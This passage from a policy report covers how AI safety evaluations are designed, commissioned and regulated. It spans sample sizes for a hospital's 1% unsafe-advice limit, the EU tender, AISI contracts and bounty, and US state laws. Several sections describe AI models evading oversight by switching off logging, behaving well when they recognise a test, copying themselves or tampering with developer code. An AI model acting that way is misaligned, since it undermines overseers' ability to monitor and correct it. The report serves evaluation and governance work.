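As a remedy, they propose that developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review the justifications. For high-risk systems, regulators could halt development if the justifications are inadequate.

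Publishing the assumptions would take little effort, and a deployer could ask a supplier for the same list. Halting development when the assumptions can't be justified is far more demanding. Barnett and Thiergart think that several of them cannot be justified today, so a regulator who applied their rule strictly might have to stop work on the most advanced models now. Some supporters would accept that. A regulator who would not can still require the list, which at least shows where a safety claim depends on judgement.

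The problem has persisted since 2024. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research said it was very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the settings tested.

### A hospital with a 1% limit

Some decisions translate well into questions that an evaluator can test. For example, a hospital's medical director might allow an AI assistant to answer doctors' questions about treatment only if fewer than 1% of its answers contain unsafe advice.

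Suppose the true rate of unsafe answers is exactly 1%. The chance that *n* independent answers are all safe is then 0.99ⁿ. The hospital wants an assistant this bad to have less than a 5% chance of passing, which is what 95% confidence means here. The test therefore needs at least 299 cases, because 0.99²⁹⁸ is 5.004% and 0.99²⁹⁹ is 4.95%. If the true rate is above 1%, passing is even less likely, so 299 independent cases with no unsafe answer support the claim that the rate is below 1%.

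*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure. Doctors have a quicker version of the calculation, described for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995). If a complication has not occurred in *n* patients, its highest plausible rate is about 3/*n*. A limit of 1% therefore requires about 300 cases with no complications.

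An assistant with a rate of 1% or more would pass the test less than one time in 20, but this does not mean there is a 95% chance that the tested assistant is safe.

If the hospital is willing to accept one unsafe answer, it has to count two ways of passing, with no failures or with exactly one. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of passing is:

0.99ⁿ + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹

This sum first falls below 5% at *n* = 473, where the two parts are about 0.9% and 4.1%. Accepting two unsafe answers takes 628 cases. The hospital needs more cases as the observed rate gets closer to the limit, and *CORE-RL* (2026) describes the same pattern for systems that learn by trial and error. A looser standard needs far fewer cases. About 45 cases with no unsafe answers are enough to support a limit of 5% at 90% confidence.

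The hospital must choose between these plans before it starts. If it runs 299 cases and adds 174 more, to reach 473, only after finding one unsafe answer, it gives the assistant two chances to pass. An assistant that truly gives unsafe answers 1% of the time would then have an overall chance of passing of about 7.6%, higher than under either plan alone.

Allowing one failure makes the test less likely to reject a good assistant. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the hospital's limit, would pass the 299-case test, which allows no failures, only 74% of the time. It would pass the 473-case test, which allows one, 92% of the time. An assistant with a failure rate of 0.5% also meets the limit, but it would pass the two tests only 22% and 32% of the time. The hospital would need a considerably larger test to pass such an assistant reliably.

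The 5% standard is a convention, and the hospital could choose a different one. Kaur derives the standard from how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator that considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, would need 915 clean cases. A hospital that feared lawsuits or deaths more than delay would also want more than the 299 cases the 5% standard requires.

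### What counts as unsafe, and who decides

The calculation depends on a definition of unsafe advice. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) uses separate measures for unsafe content, concrete harmful instructions and the quality of refusals. An assistant that refused every question would do well on the first two measures even though it would be useless.

Medical advice can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 29 physicians judged which recommended actions would help or harm patients in a set of medical consultations. The worst of 24 AI systems gave advice that could cause severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, according to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A hospital that counted only bad instructions would miss most of these errors.

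These figures also suggest 1% is a demanding limit. *No-Harm-Jury* cites another study, of 222 patient questions, in which models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 gave unsafe answers 5–13% of the time. Both models are now old, but an assistant with a 5% rate would give its first unsafe answer after 20 cases on average, so the hospital could abandon a bad product without paying for the full test.

Someone also has to mark the answers. Suppose the hospital uses a language model as the judge, and it misses one unsafe answer in five. A true unsafe-answer rate of 1% then looks like 0.8%, and the hospital needs 373 clean cases instead of 299. If the judge also marks some safe answers as unsafe, even a perfect assistant may fail. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) corrects for these errors by having people mark a small sample, which the testers use to estimate how often the judge errs. The smaller the sample,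 the stricter the pass mark. A more accurate judge reduces the number of cases needed.

### When the cases do not resemble real use

The figure of 299 holds only if the cases are independent and resemble the questions the assistant will receive. Cases in test sets are often not independent. For example, the 1,100 items in the NOHARM benchmark consist of 100 clinical cases and 1,000 variations on them. An assistant that misunderstands one case will probably get several of its variations wrong too.

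Kaur uses a standard correction for this. If each group contains *m* similar cases and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the tester divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. If the hospital writes 30 scenarios in ten wordings each, with a correlation of 0.1, its 300 cases are worth only about 158 independent ones. With no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is then about 1.9%, nearly twice the limit. The correction is approximate, but ignoring the correlation always makes a clean result look stronger than it is.

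The second assumption matters more. Suppose that 10% of doctors' questions concern children, the test set contains only questions about adults, and the assistant gives unsafe advice on 15% of questions about children. It would then give unsafe advice on at least 1.5% of all questions, yet it could answer every test case safely. Kaur makes the general point that a test with no failures places no limit on the failure rate in real use unless something links the test cases to the real ones.

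Kaur also compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries, so a hospital should not assume that a ready-made test reflects its own work. The tests may still imitate attackers well, because the sample of real queries represented ordinary use.

The hospital can instead begin with its records. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes estimating how often each type of case occurs in real operation and drawing test cases at random in those proportions. If a test set already exists, the testers can give more weight to the types it underrepresents, but weighting cannot help with children if the set contains none.

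A test with the right mix of topics can still mislead if its questions are tidier than real cases. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) notes that medical benchmarks usually supply a complete patient history written by experts, whereas real patients leave things out. The paper also cites a study of an AI system in 16 Kenyan clinics. The system's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but the system made harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians followed the harmful advice, at least partly, in 59% of those cases, although follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. A hospital therefore needs to know how its doctors respond to bad advice as well as how often the system gives it.

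### The request on one page

The hospital can now write a request that an evaluator could price and carry out. The details are invented.

| Item | What the hospital asks for |
|---|---|
| Decision | The medical director will decide on 1 March whether doctors on two wards may use the assistant in a three-month pilot. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. |
| Harm | A doctor follows wrong or incomplete advice, and a patient suffers serious harm. |
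| Question | Do fewer than 1% of answers contain unsafe advice, at 95% confidence? |
| Unsafe advice | Advice that could cause serious harm if a doctor followed it. This includes leaving out an urgent test, treatment or referral, and refusing to answer when the doctor needs that information. |
| System | The finished product, with the hospital's own instructions and the supplier's safeguards switched on. |
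| Cases | 473 questions, drawn at random from those that doctors on the two wards asked specialists last year, with one question per patient and no personal details. The evaluator may use 100 other questions to adjust the set-up. |
| Marking | Two doctors mark each answer separately, and a third settles disagreements. |
| Pass mark | No more than one unsafe answer. |
| Human baseline | Junior doctors answer 100 of the same questions without the assistant. The markers do not know who wrote which answer. |
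| Report | One page with the verdict first, then the number of cases and unsafe answers, and the highest plausible rate. An appendix gives every unsafe answer in full and states who paid for the test and what access the evaluator had. |
| Assumptions | The evaluator explains why last year's questions should resemble those that doctors will ask the assistant, and how often the markers might miss unsafe advice. |
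| Expiry | After six months, or sooner if the supplier changes the model, the hospital changes its instructions or another ward wants to use the assistant. |

At five minutes per answer, the two main markers would need about 96 hours in total to mark the assistant's 473 answers and the junior doctors' 100. That is substantial work, but little enough for a hospital to consider. The junior doctors' answers are a baseline for context. They are too few to show whether junior doctors meet a 1% limit, but they can reveal a large difference between the assistant and current practice.

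Doctors may ask an AI questions that they would never ask a senior colleague, and the hospital cannot learn this from old records. So passing the evaluation leads only to a pilot, in which the hospital can see what doctors ask and whether they notice bad advice. The pilot also lets the hospital check the assumption about last year's questions.

The expiry conditions make the result harder to misuse. Gekker and colleagues advise designers to estimate how long a set of tests will stay relevant, but the reports examined for *Audit Cards* gave no expiry conditions. A hospital that asks for these conditions in advance doesn't have to work them out later.

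### A question that no single rate can answer

A regulator might want to know whether a model would evade human oversight, for instance by switching off the software that records its actions. The regulator could ask, as the hospital did, whether the rate is below 1%, but the answer would mean very little.

The hospital could draw cases from its records. Nobody has a record of all the occasions on which a model might evade oversight, so the evaluator would have to invent them, and the measured rate would depend on the ones they invented. The regulator's question is also about a disposition, which evaluators cannot observe directly. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) recommends that evaluators decide at the outset whether their claim is about a construct, such as this disposition, or a criterion. Unsafe answers are close to a criterion, since doctors can mark and count them.

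The limit would also have to be far lower, because a model may carry out millions of tasks and one serious evasion could be too many. Kaur calculates that a test with no failures needs 29,956 independent cases to support a limit of one in 10,000, and 299,572 to support one in 100,000.

Adding test cases may not help, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that a model may have noticed a test even if it doesn't mention it. Kaur argues that if a model follows a single policy of good behaviour whenever it suspects a test, thousands of cases will mostly show that same policy.

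The regulator can learn more from several narrower questions. Can the model switch off the recording software when testers tell it to? Does it do so unprompted when the software interferes with its task? Would the deployer's monitoring detect this? Each question needs its own tests, and the answers do not combine into one percentage.

For the second question, Kaur suggests checking the testing method on a reference model known to have the trait and on one that is acceptable. Suppose the method exposes the trait in 90% of attempts on the reference model and raises a false alarm in 10% of attempts on the acceptable one. A single clean attempt would then provide as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. These figures are illustrative, and the method works only if the reference model resembles the model being tested.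 If the tested model hides the trait better than the reference model does, a clean result is weaker evidence.

Testers who reproduce an evasion have shown that the model is capable of it, but if they find none, they have shown only that their methods did not produce one. The regulator could therefore specify in the request that one reproduced evasion will trigger stricter controls. It could also specify that if testers find none, the model may be used only under the conditions tested, and only if outside experts accept the evaluator's assumptions.

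## How do governments use contracts, grants and prizes to get evaluations built?

A government body that wants an evaluation built can use its own staff, hire contractors, give grants to outside researchers, or pay for any submission that meets its criteria. A contract lets the government set the question in detail, while a grant leaves more of the choice to the researcher. Whoever builds the test also needs access to the model, which funding doesn't always secure.

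### The EU's €9 million tender

The EU's AI Office is buying tests, and the risk analysis behind them, through a European Commission tender titled *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*. According to the official notice, the purchase is based on three articles of the AI Act. Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor compliance, Article 92 lets it evaluate general-purpose models, and Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a risk or restrict a model. The contractors will support this enforcement work, so they know from the start who will use their tests and what kinds of decisions the tests could inform.

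The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported a total of €9.08 million in six lots, which organisations could bid for separately. SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gave the value of each:

| Lot | Subject | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN weapons | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyberattacks, including finding security holes and writing hacking tools | €2 million |
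| 3 | Loss of control over autonomous or deceptive systems | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech or health | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software for testing models that act over many steps with tools | €1.08 million |

*Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), on the Romanian tender site licitatia.ro, lists the tender's estimated value as €9.33 million, €250,000 more than the total of its six lots.

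The five risk lots follow roughly the same order of work, though the amount of each kind varies by lot. Contractors first hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. They then build new evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission, and fit existing public tests into a common framework with them. They also write a standard procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments. Throughout the contract, they run complex evaluations on request, such as red teaming and uplift studies, and brief the Commission on new models, incidents and testing methods.

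Gekker and colleagues similarly recommend settling the decision and the risk model before designing a test. AI Office staff take part in the workshops, so before a contractor spends months on a scenario, they can rule it out if it would never lead to enforcement. The briefings and on-request work also let the office raise new questions for about three years.

The private tools are held-out tests, so AI developers never see the questions and cannot train their models on them. But outside researchers cannot check the tests. If the Commission restricted a model because of a private test, the developer would probably demand to know how the test worked. The Commission would then have to reveal some of it or ask everyone to trust the result.

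### Who won, and what they have delivered

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the CBRN lot. Its main partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks from AI (FAR.AI, 2026, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). Three subcontractors (GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp) provide threat modelling, CBRN expertise and engineering. FAR.AI will also do red teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

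Technopolis Group, a consultancy, won the sociotechnical lot with partners including the research organisation TNO, the non-profit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare the GPAI Code of Practice. The official notice lists no winners because it was published to invite bids, and neither FAR.AI nor Technopolis has said who leads the other four lots.

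SamuelK, who works in EU procurement support, complained in 2025 that standard consultancies usually win AI tenders because they know the paperwork, though most know little about AI. The CBRN award went to specialists and Technopolis brought technical partners, but two awards from one tender are too few to show whether the complaint is generally fair.

The budgets are modest. The CBRN lot averages about €600,000 a year over three years, shared by six organisations. This money has to cover workshops, custom tests, red teaming and monitoring, so it probably leaves little for uplift studies.

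SecureBio (2026) therefore plans to use established evaluations, including its own Virology Capabilities Test, and to write new ones where they leave gaps. It will also compare models' scores with those of human experts. Using existing tests saves time and money, but SecureBio will be helping to decide how its own test fits the Commission's risk framework. The AI Office would do well to settle the scenarios first, so that the available tests don't determine which dangers it examines.

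These announcements date from the start of the contracts and describe plans. Technopolis held its first meeting with the AI Office in January 2026, and its work runs to the end of 2028. Neither Technopolis nor the CBRN partners have announced a finished risk model or test. Much of the output will be private, so outsiders may have little evidence for judging the tender even when the contracts end.

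### Contracts in Britain and the United States

AISI buys outside help through contracts awarded by its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The largest of three recent contracts went to Rethink Priorities UK in July 2025. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) lists its value as £5 million, double the initial estimate. That is more than half the value of the EU's entire tender. Eighteen organisations bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized. DSIT scored bids 70% on quality, 20% on price and 10% on social value.

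The published description promises research and evaluations to support "key decision-makers" on AI security risks, but doesn't specify who they are or what they need to decide. AISI may have specified this privately. The EU notice, by contrast, shows which enforcement powers the tests are meant to support.

In a smaller contract with more clearly identified users, DSIT (2026) paid RAND Europe £348,959 for six months' work on methods to identify and monitor risks from the use of AI in critical national infrastructure. The intended users include government departments and key regulators. However, the regulators did not commission the work themselves, and the monitoring methods are not tests, though they could show where new tests are needed.

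In October 2025 AISI also hired SaferAI to review its risk assessment methods, for £63,542.92. DSIT received one bid and cited an "absence of competition for technical reasons" in its notice, *Justification* (2025). SaferAI is a partner in the EU's CBRN consortium as well.

SecureBio also works for two governments. It describes its EU work as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the US centre then called CAISI. Its announcement does not include the value of the US contract or what the centre asked it to measure. When a few organisations serve several governments, each government gets experienced people and can compare results more easily. But the same experts then decide which biological scenarios are worth testing, so the governments may share blind spots. If they do, agreement between a US test and an EU test is weaker evidence than agreement between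 tests designed by different experts.

AISI sometimes builds a test jointly with a contractor. It built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, with the US security firm SpecterOps, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence, helped to review the network's security design. In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of the network's research systems. The NCSC used this result in its own advice, urging British organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

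Despite this expertise, a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The network also had no human defenders, and an NCSC official warned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The test took five months to build, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), so a joint project like this suits needs a government can foresee.

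### AISI's bounty

For its November 2024 bounty, AISI chose the type of danger and the judging criteria, and invited anyone to propose tests of whether a model can carry out risky tasks on its own, such as copying itself across the internet. It also offered to buy or license agent scaffolding (the tools, prompts and error handling that help a model complete long tasks). Better scaffolding draws out more of a model's abilities, so AISI would be less likely to underestimate them.

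Applicants to the bounty first submitted a design, which AISI's technical staff reviewed. Those who went on to build an evaluation received £2,000 for computing costs. AISI expected to pay £100–200 per hour of development, or £3,000–£15,000 for a successful task. At those rates, a successful task would take between 15 and 150 hours of work.

AISI paid the full bounty only for finished evaluations that met its criteria, so builders could work for weeks and earn nothing beyond the £2,000. Contractors usually have more security, but contracts are harder to win. SamuelK advised organisations with fewer than 15 people not to bid for the EU tender without a partner. Individuals could enter AISI's bounty, and AISI offered to match applicants who had similar ideas.

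AISI received more interest in the bounty than it expected and extended the first deadline by two weeks. Finished work was due by 15 March 2025. AISI's list of organisational announcements, which runs to February 2026, includes the bounty's launch but no results. Outsiders cannot say whether the bounty was good value without knowing how many tests AISI bought or used.

A bounty works best when the buyer can describe success in advance and check it easily. AISI could run a submitted task on existing models, using its own testing software. Checking whether the task represents a real danger is harder, because that depends on the risk model. AISI therefore published the risk models and example tasks it wanted applicants to consult.

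### Grants

AISI puts its total grant funding at more than £15 million, and much of the work it funds is not about building tests. Its systemic safety programme, which selected 20 projects in April 2025, offered up to £200,000 per project for research on managing the risks of AI across society. AISI described model evaluation as only one part of that subject. The Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, announced its first 60 projects in February 2026. With its partners, it had £27 million.

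Such grants increase the number of people who can do safety research, and some of them may later build evaluations. But a regulator that needs a particular question answered by a particular date cannot rely on a grant recipient having chosen that question.

Grants also take staff time. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) regard AISI's technical staff as its most important asset and argue that it should avoid becoming a research funder. AISI already reviews applications and oversees a portfolio of projects, so following their advice would mean limiting this work or handing it over. The case for this depends on whether another body could run the grants equally well, which they do not examine in detail.

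### Four ways to divide the work

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, compare four ways to get an evaluation built:

- **In-house.** A public body builds the test. It can use classified information and is independent of AI companies, but the work is expensive and does little to develop outside evaluators.
- **Joint development.** A public body works with contractors. It gains their expertise and can oversee them closely, but coordination takes time and money.
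- **Funding third parties.** A public body, foundation or AI company pays outsiders to work independently. Several teams can experiment and repeat one another's work, but the public body has less control over quality.
- **AI companies.** Developers build the tests. They have the expertise and the models, but also an interest in favourable results.

The EU tender and Zero Energy are examples of joint development, and AISI's grants fund third parties. The bounty falls between the two, because AISI set the standards and gave feedback while outsiders did the building.

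To choose among the four, Thurnherr and colleagues first ask who can build the test. That depends on the skills and security clearance required, the cost, and how much access to the model the builder needs. A set of exam questions can work for any model, so its builder may need no special access. A test that adapts its prompts to one model requires much more access.

They then ask which of the capable builders is most suitable. If harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, speed matters most. If the harm would be severe, the builder's incentives matter more, and a publicly accountable body should play a larger role. The government should also consider whether it could tell if an outsider's test was faulty. Good documentation and independent replication make faults easier to detect, which makes it safer to leave the work to someone with a conflict of interest.

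Two biological examples show how the method works. The first is a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. The test may require classified information and extensive access to the model, and the possible harm is very large, so Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that public bodies should build the test in-house.

In the second example, the model helps someone by explaining public information. An uplift study could measure how much this helps. Building the study doesn't require special access, but few people have the necessary expertise. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies fund several third parties, and possibly also require AI companies to build tests that others can verify.

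The uplift study is expected to be fairly cheap to develop because it involves no long technical process. Running it would cost much more, so a government that budgeted only for design could end up with a study it can't afford to run.

The EU tender doesn't separate biological risks in this way, since one consortium covers the whole CBRN subject. Thurnherr and colleagues again recommend funding third parties for tests of cyber misuse that only send a model prompts and read its replies. AISI departed from this advice too, but Zero Energy was a much larger project, and the NCSC's involvement may have justified closer government control.

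The recommendations suit some of the people who made them. The 15 authors include staff of SecureBio and Apollo Research, which both develop evaluations and could benefit from more public funding. Another author worked at AISI. The group also has direct experience of the work, and acknowledges that several of its criteria depend on questions that researchers have not yet studied well.

### Evaluators who depend on developers

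An AI company that tests its own model has a reason to prefer a reassuring result. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that independent evaluators may also hesitate to publish unfavorable results if they need repeat business from the developers they assess. An evaluator that needs early access to a developer's next model faces the same pressure, even if the developer doesn't pay it.

One remedy is for a public body to act as a broker, arranging access to models for evaluators. If it also pays them, they depend less on contracts with developers. The broker can also see the terms of each arrangement and check that evaluators are examining the right risks. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest other measures, such as accrediting evaluators and requiring developers to register safety tests before running them. Registration would make it harder to hide an unwelcome result.

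Government funding also makes evaluators dependent on their funder. A contractor hoping for a renewal may avoid telling officials that their risk model is wrong. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that if officials specify their needs too confidently, evaluators may stop looking for dangers outside the specification. They also worry that shrinking public budgets could hurt the field if it relied on a single government institute.

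The same organisation may also supply tests to both a regulator and the companies it regulates. Prandi and colleagues found a SecureBio test among the tests OpenAI and Anthropic used, and SecureBio now builds tests for the AI Office. This is not evidence of bias, because companies can use a test without paying or influencing its developers. But the AI Office has good reason to ask all its contractors how much of their income and access comes from the companies it regulates.

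### The 2026 dispute over British access

A broker can offer evaluators only the access it has, and AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. In July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark was asked whether the government would give AISI statutory powers. She replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). AISI continued to rely on voluntary agreements with developers, most of them American.

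On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic responded by suspending access for every customer, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The restrictions worried other countries' testing institutes, and delegates at a meeting in Seoul asked for earlier access to relevant US government information before any similar action (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*).

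Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. No developer had previously kept a major model from AISI before launch, according to the Financial Times account relayed in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. Comparable American organisations did receive access, and Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the older Mythos 5.

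In late September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The US government wanted to be sure the models were secure before companies shared them with partners. British officials played down the effect.

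The White House reversed its position 17 days after the Politico report, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, The Indian Express reported. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although the American request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's Zero Energy results are better evidence that access resumed. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. It is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

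Narayan said he was confident about access to the latest models, but that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" while it relied on other countries' technology. Losing access to a model can waste a large investment by whoever commissioned the evaluations. AISI could have spent months and millions of pounds on a test and then had no new model to run it on.

Article 92 gives the EU a stronger legal position than AISI. But when AISI's arrangements hold, it can test a model before release, whereas the access that the GPAI Code of Practice promises to independent evaluators begins only when people may already be using the model.

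Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Parliament would have to pass legislation to give AISI the power to compel access. Such a law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. It would be much less useful if the US government had told a US company not to share an unreleased model, because the company could delay its British launch. They would rather AISI relied less on early access. They suggest that AISI help set requirements for British evaluation firms. The national accreditation service could then certify the firms, giving government departments a list of trusted suppliers. Those firms would still need models to test, but departments could make access a condition of buying an AI system.

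## How do rules, consultations and published agendas tell researchers what to measure?

Researchers without a government contract can still learn much of what officials want to know from the laws, calls for advice and research agendas that governments publish. Most of these documents list dangers but no tests for them, so somebody else has to design the tests.

### Four risks in the EU's code

Signatories of the GPAI Code of Practice promise to assess four large-scale risks from their most capable models: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they write scenarios describing how the harm could come about, evaluate what the model can do and tends to do, and report the results to the AI Office. They may choose among methods such as question sets, red teaming, simulations and uplift studies. Anyone who builds evaluations therefore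 knows which four risks the AI Office will ask about, but not which results it would consider worrying.

Much of the list was already familiar to AI companies from their own policies, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares. In the first edition, from August 2024, METR noted that every policy it studied had thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Its examples were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research, but not manipulation.

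Manipulation is also hard to turn into a test. The Code defines it as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. An evaluator still needs to know whom to test and how large an effect matters. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, develops risk scenarios for harmful manipulation.

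Suppose a foreign government uses a model to hold personalised conversations with a million undecided voters. An evaluator could ask volunteers to talk to the model, then compare the change in their voting intentions with the change among people who read an ordinary leaflet. If the scenario were instead a model slowly misleading a minister who relies on it for advice, that experiment would be useless, and the evaluator would have to follow a few well-informed people over a long period.

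The companies on the taskforce know how people use their models, which should help them write realistic scenarios. But they also have a reason to prefer scenarios in which their models look safe. Election authorities and outside researchers are not signatories, so the AI Office has to bring in their concerns. The office can also compare the companies' scenarios with those from the contractors on the manipulation lot of its tender.

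Rules can affect when evaluators test as well as what they test. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* reports that AI companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The EU code and two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers to plan for the risks of internal use. To assess those risks, an evaluator would need to find out whether the model could, for example, tamper with the company's own code unnoticed. Testing whether the public could misuse the model doesn't help much with this.

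### Why the AI Act leaves the method open

The AI Act requires some providers to evaluate their AI systems but does not specify a benchmark, a metric or a pass mark. Article 55 obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as AI for recruitment, to have a quality management system, which implies repeatable testing.

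El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, found the same pattern in the United States. NIST's voluntary risk framework recommends documented test sets, metrics and tools, but does not define how much evaluation is enough. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, bases the evidence needed for an AI system on the context in which people will use it, and sets no fixed performance threshold.

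El Filali and Bedar think regulators avoid detailed rules on evaluation because it is technical, changes quickly and depends on how a system is built. A detailed rule would soon be obsolete. If legislators had written the exam benchmark MMLU into the AI Act, companies would now have to run a test that the best models have effectively solved. El Filali and Bedar infer this explanation from the legal texts, without testimony from the people who drafted them, but the MMLU example makes it plausible.

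This flexibility lets providers define the test. A company can pick an easy one and argue that it reflects the state of the art, and a regulator who disagrees has little in the law to cite.

The EU asks standards bodies to supply the missing methods. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for standards for high-risk AI systems on ten subjects, including risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Committees of experts, most of them nominated by national standards bodies, write the standards. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published its reference, authorities presume that a company following it meets the matching legal requirements. Companies therefore have a strong reason to use the standard's test methods.

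A request for standards turns a legal requirement such as accuracy into a formal assignment with a deadline, but the standards committee decides what to measure and may let the company set the pass mark. Experts give their time over several years, which large companies can spare more easily than patient groups or small deployers. The standards are late, and the Act allows the Commission to write common specifications itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver. Providers of general-purpose models can rely on the Code until a standard for them exists.

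### State laws about auditors

Several American states have passed laws about the people who test AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares these laws, many of which concern independent verification organisations (IVOs). These are licensed expert bodies that would check whether an AI system meets set criteria.

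California passed two laws in September 2026. Under SB 813, an organisation can become a designated IVO by showing a state agency that it has expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer or deployer has to hire one. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Neither law specifies what evaluators should measure. Together they could create demand for evaluations if buyers, insurers or courts come to prefer designated evaluators, but the state has not guaranteed any.

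From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit covering catastrophic risk. This guarantees demand for audits, but catastrophic risk is a broad subject. An auditor would still have to judge, for example, whether a developer had done enough if it tested a model's knowledge of viruses but not its ability to plan an experiment.

Connecticut may end up with more precise questions. A pilot programme it passed in May 2026 lets the state select up to five independent verification organisations to assess AI systems against risk standards that it sets. Companies take part voluntarily, and those that pass can use the result to support their case in civil lawsuits. An Ohio bill, by contrast, would let each licensed evaluator choose which risks to assess.

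The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment by licensed IVOs every six months. It would also have CAISI develop evaluation frameworks and standards, so the government would be responsible for the testing method as well as for requiring the tests.

Kalkar and colleagues argue that such laws confuse which companies evaluators should examine with whose decisions the evidence should support. If the compulsory audits cover only frontier companies and catastrophic risks, evaluators will become good at answering developers' questions but poor at answering anyone else's. In a survey they cite, 91% of North American respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one business function. Those organisations need evidence about how AI affects their own staff and customers. The same model may screen job applicants in one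 office and draft emails in another, and perhaps only the screening needs an independent check.

They also criticise a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. Under the bill, government would act only when an evaluation found an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. Most known harms from AI fall far below that level.

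This is a fair description of what the compulsory laws focus on, but it is less convincing as an argument for changing them, because a legal duty may matter most for catastrophic risk. A hospital has its own reasons to test a product that could harm its patients, but few customers would pay to find out whether a chatbot helps strangers build weapons.

Kalkar and colleagues want every evaluation to begin with a written plan, recorded before testing starts, that gives:

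- the question and the version of the system;
- the intended use and the people it affects;
- the methods, and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion.

Lawmakers would set the criteria for which risks need independent checks, and IVOs would apply them. Evaluators could also return a finding of insufficient evidence, so that a company could not pass by withholding information. Inadequate evidence was a problem in Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency depended on an outside developer and failed to give state auditors credible, complete and timely data about an algorithmic system.

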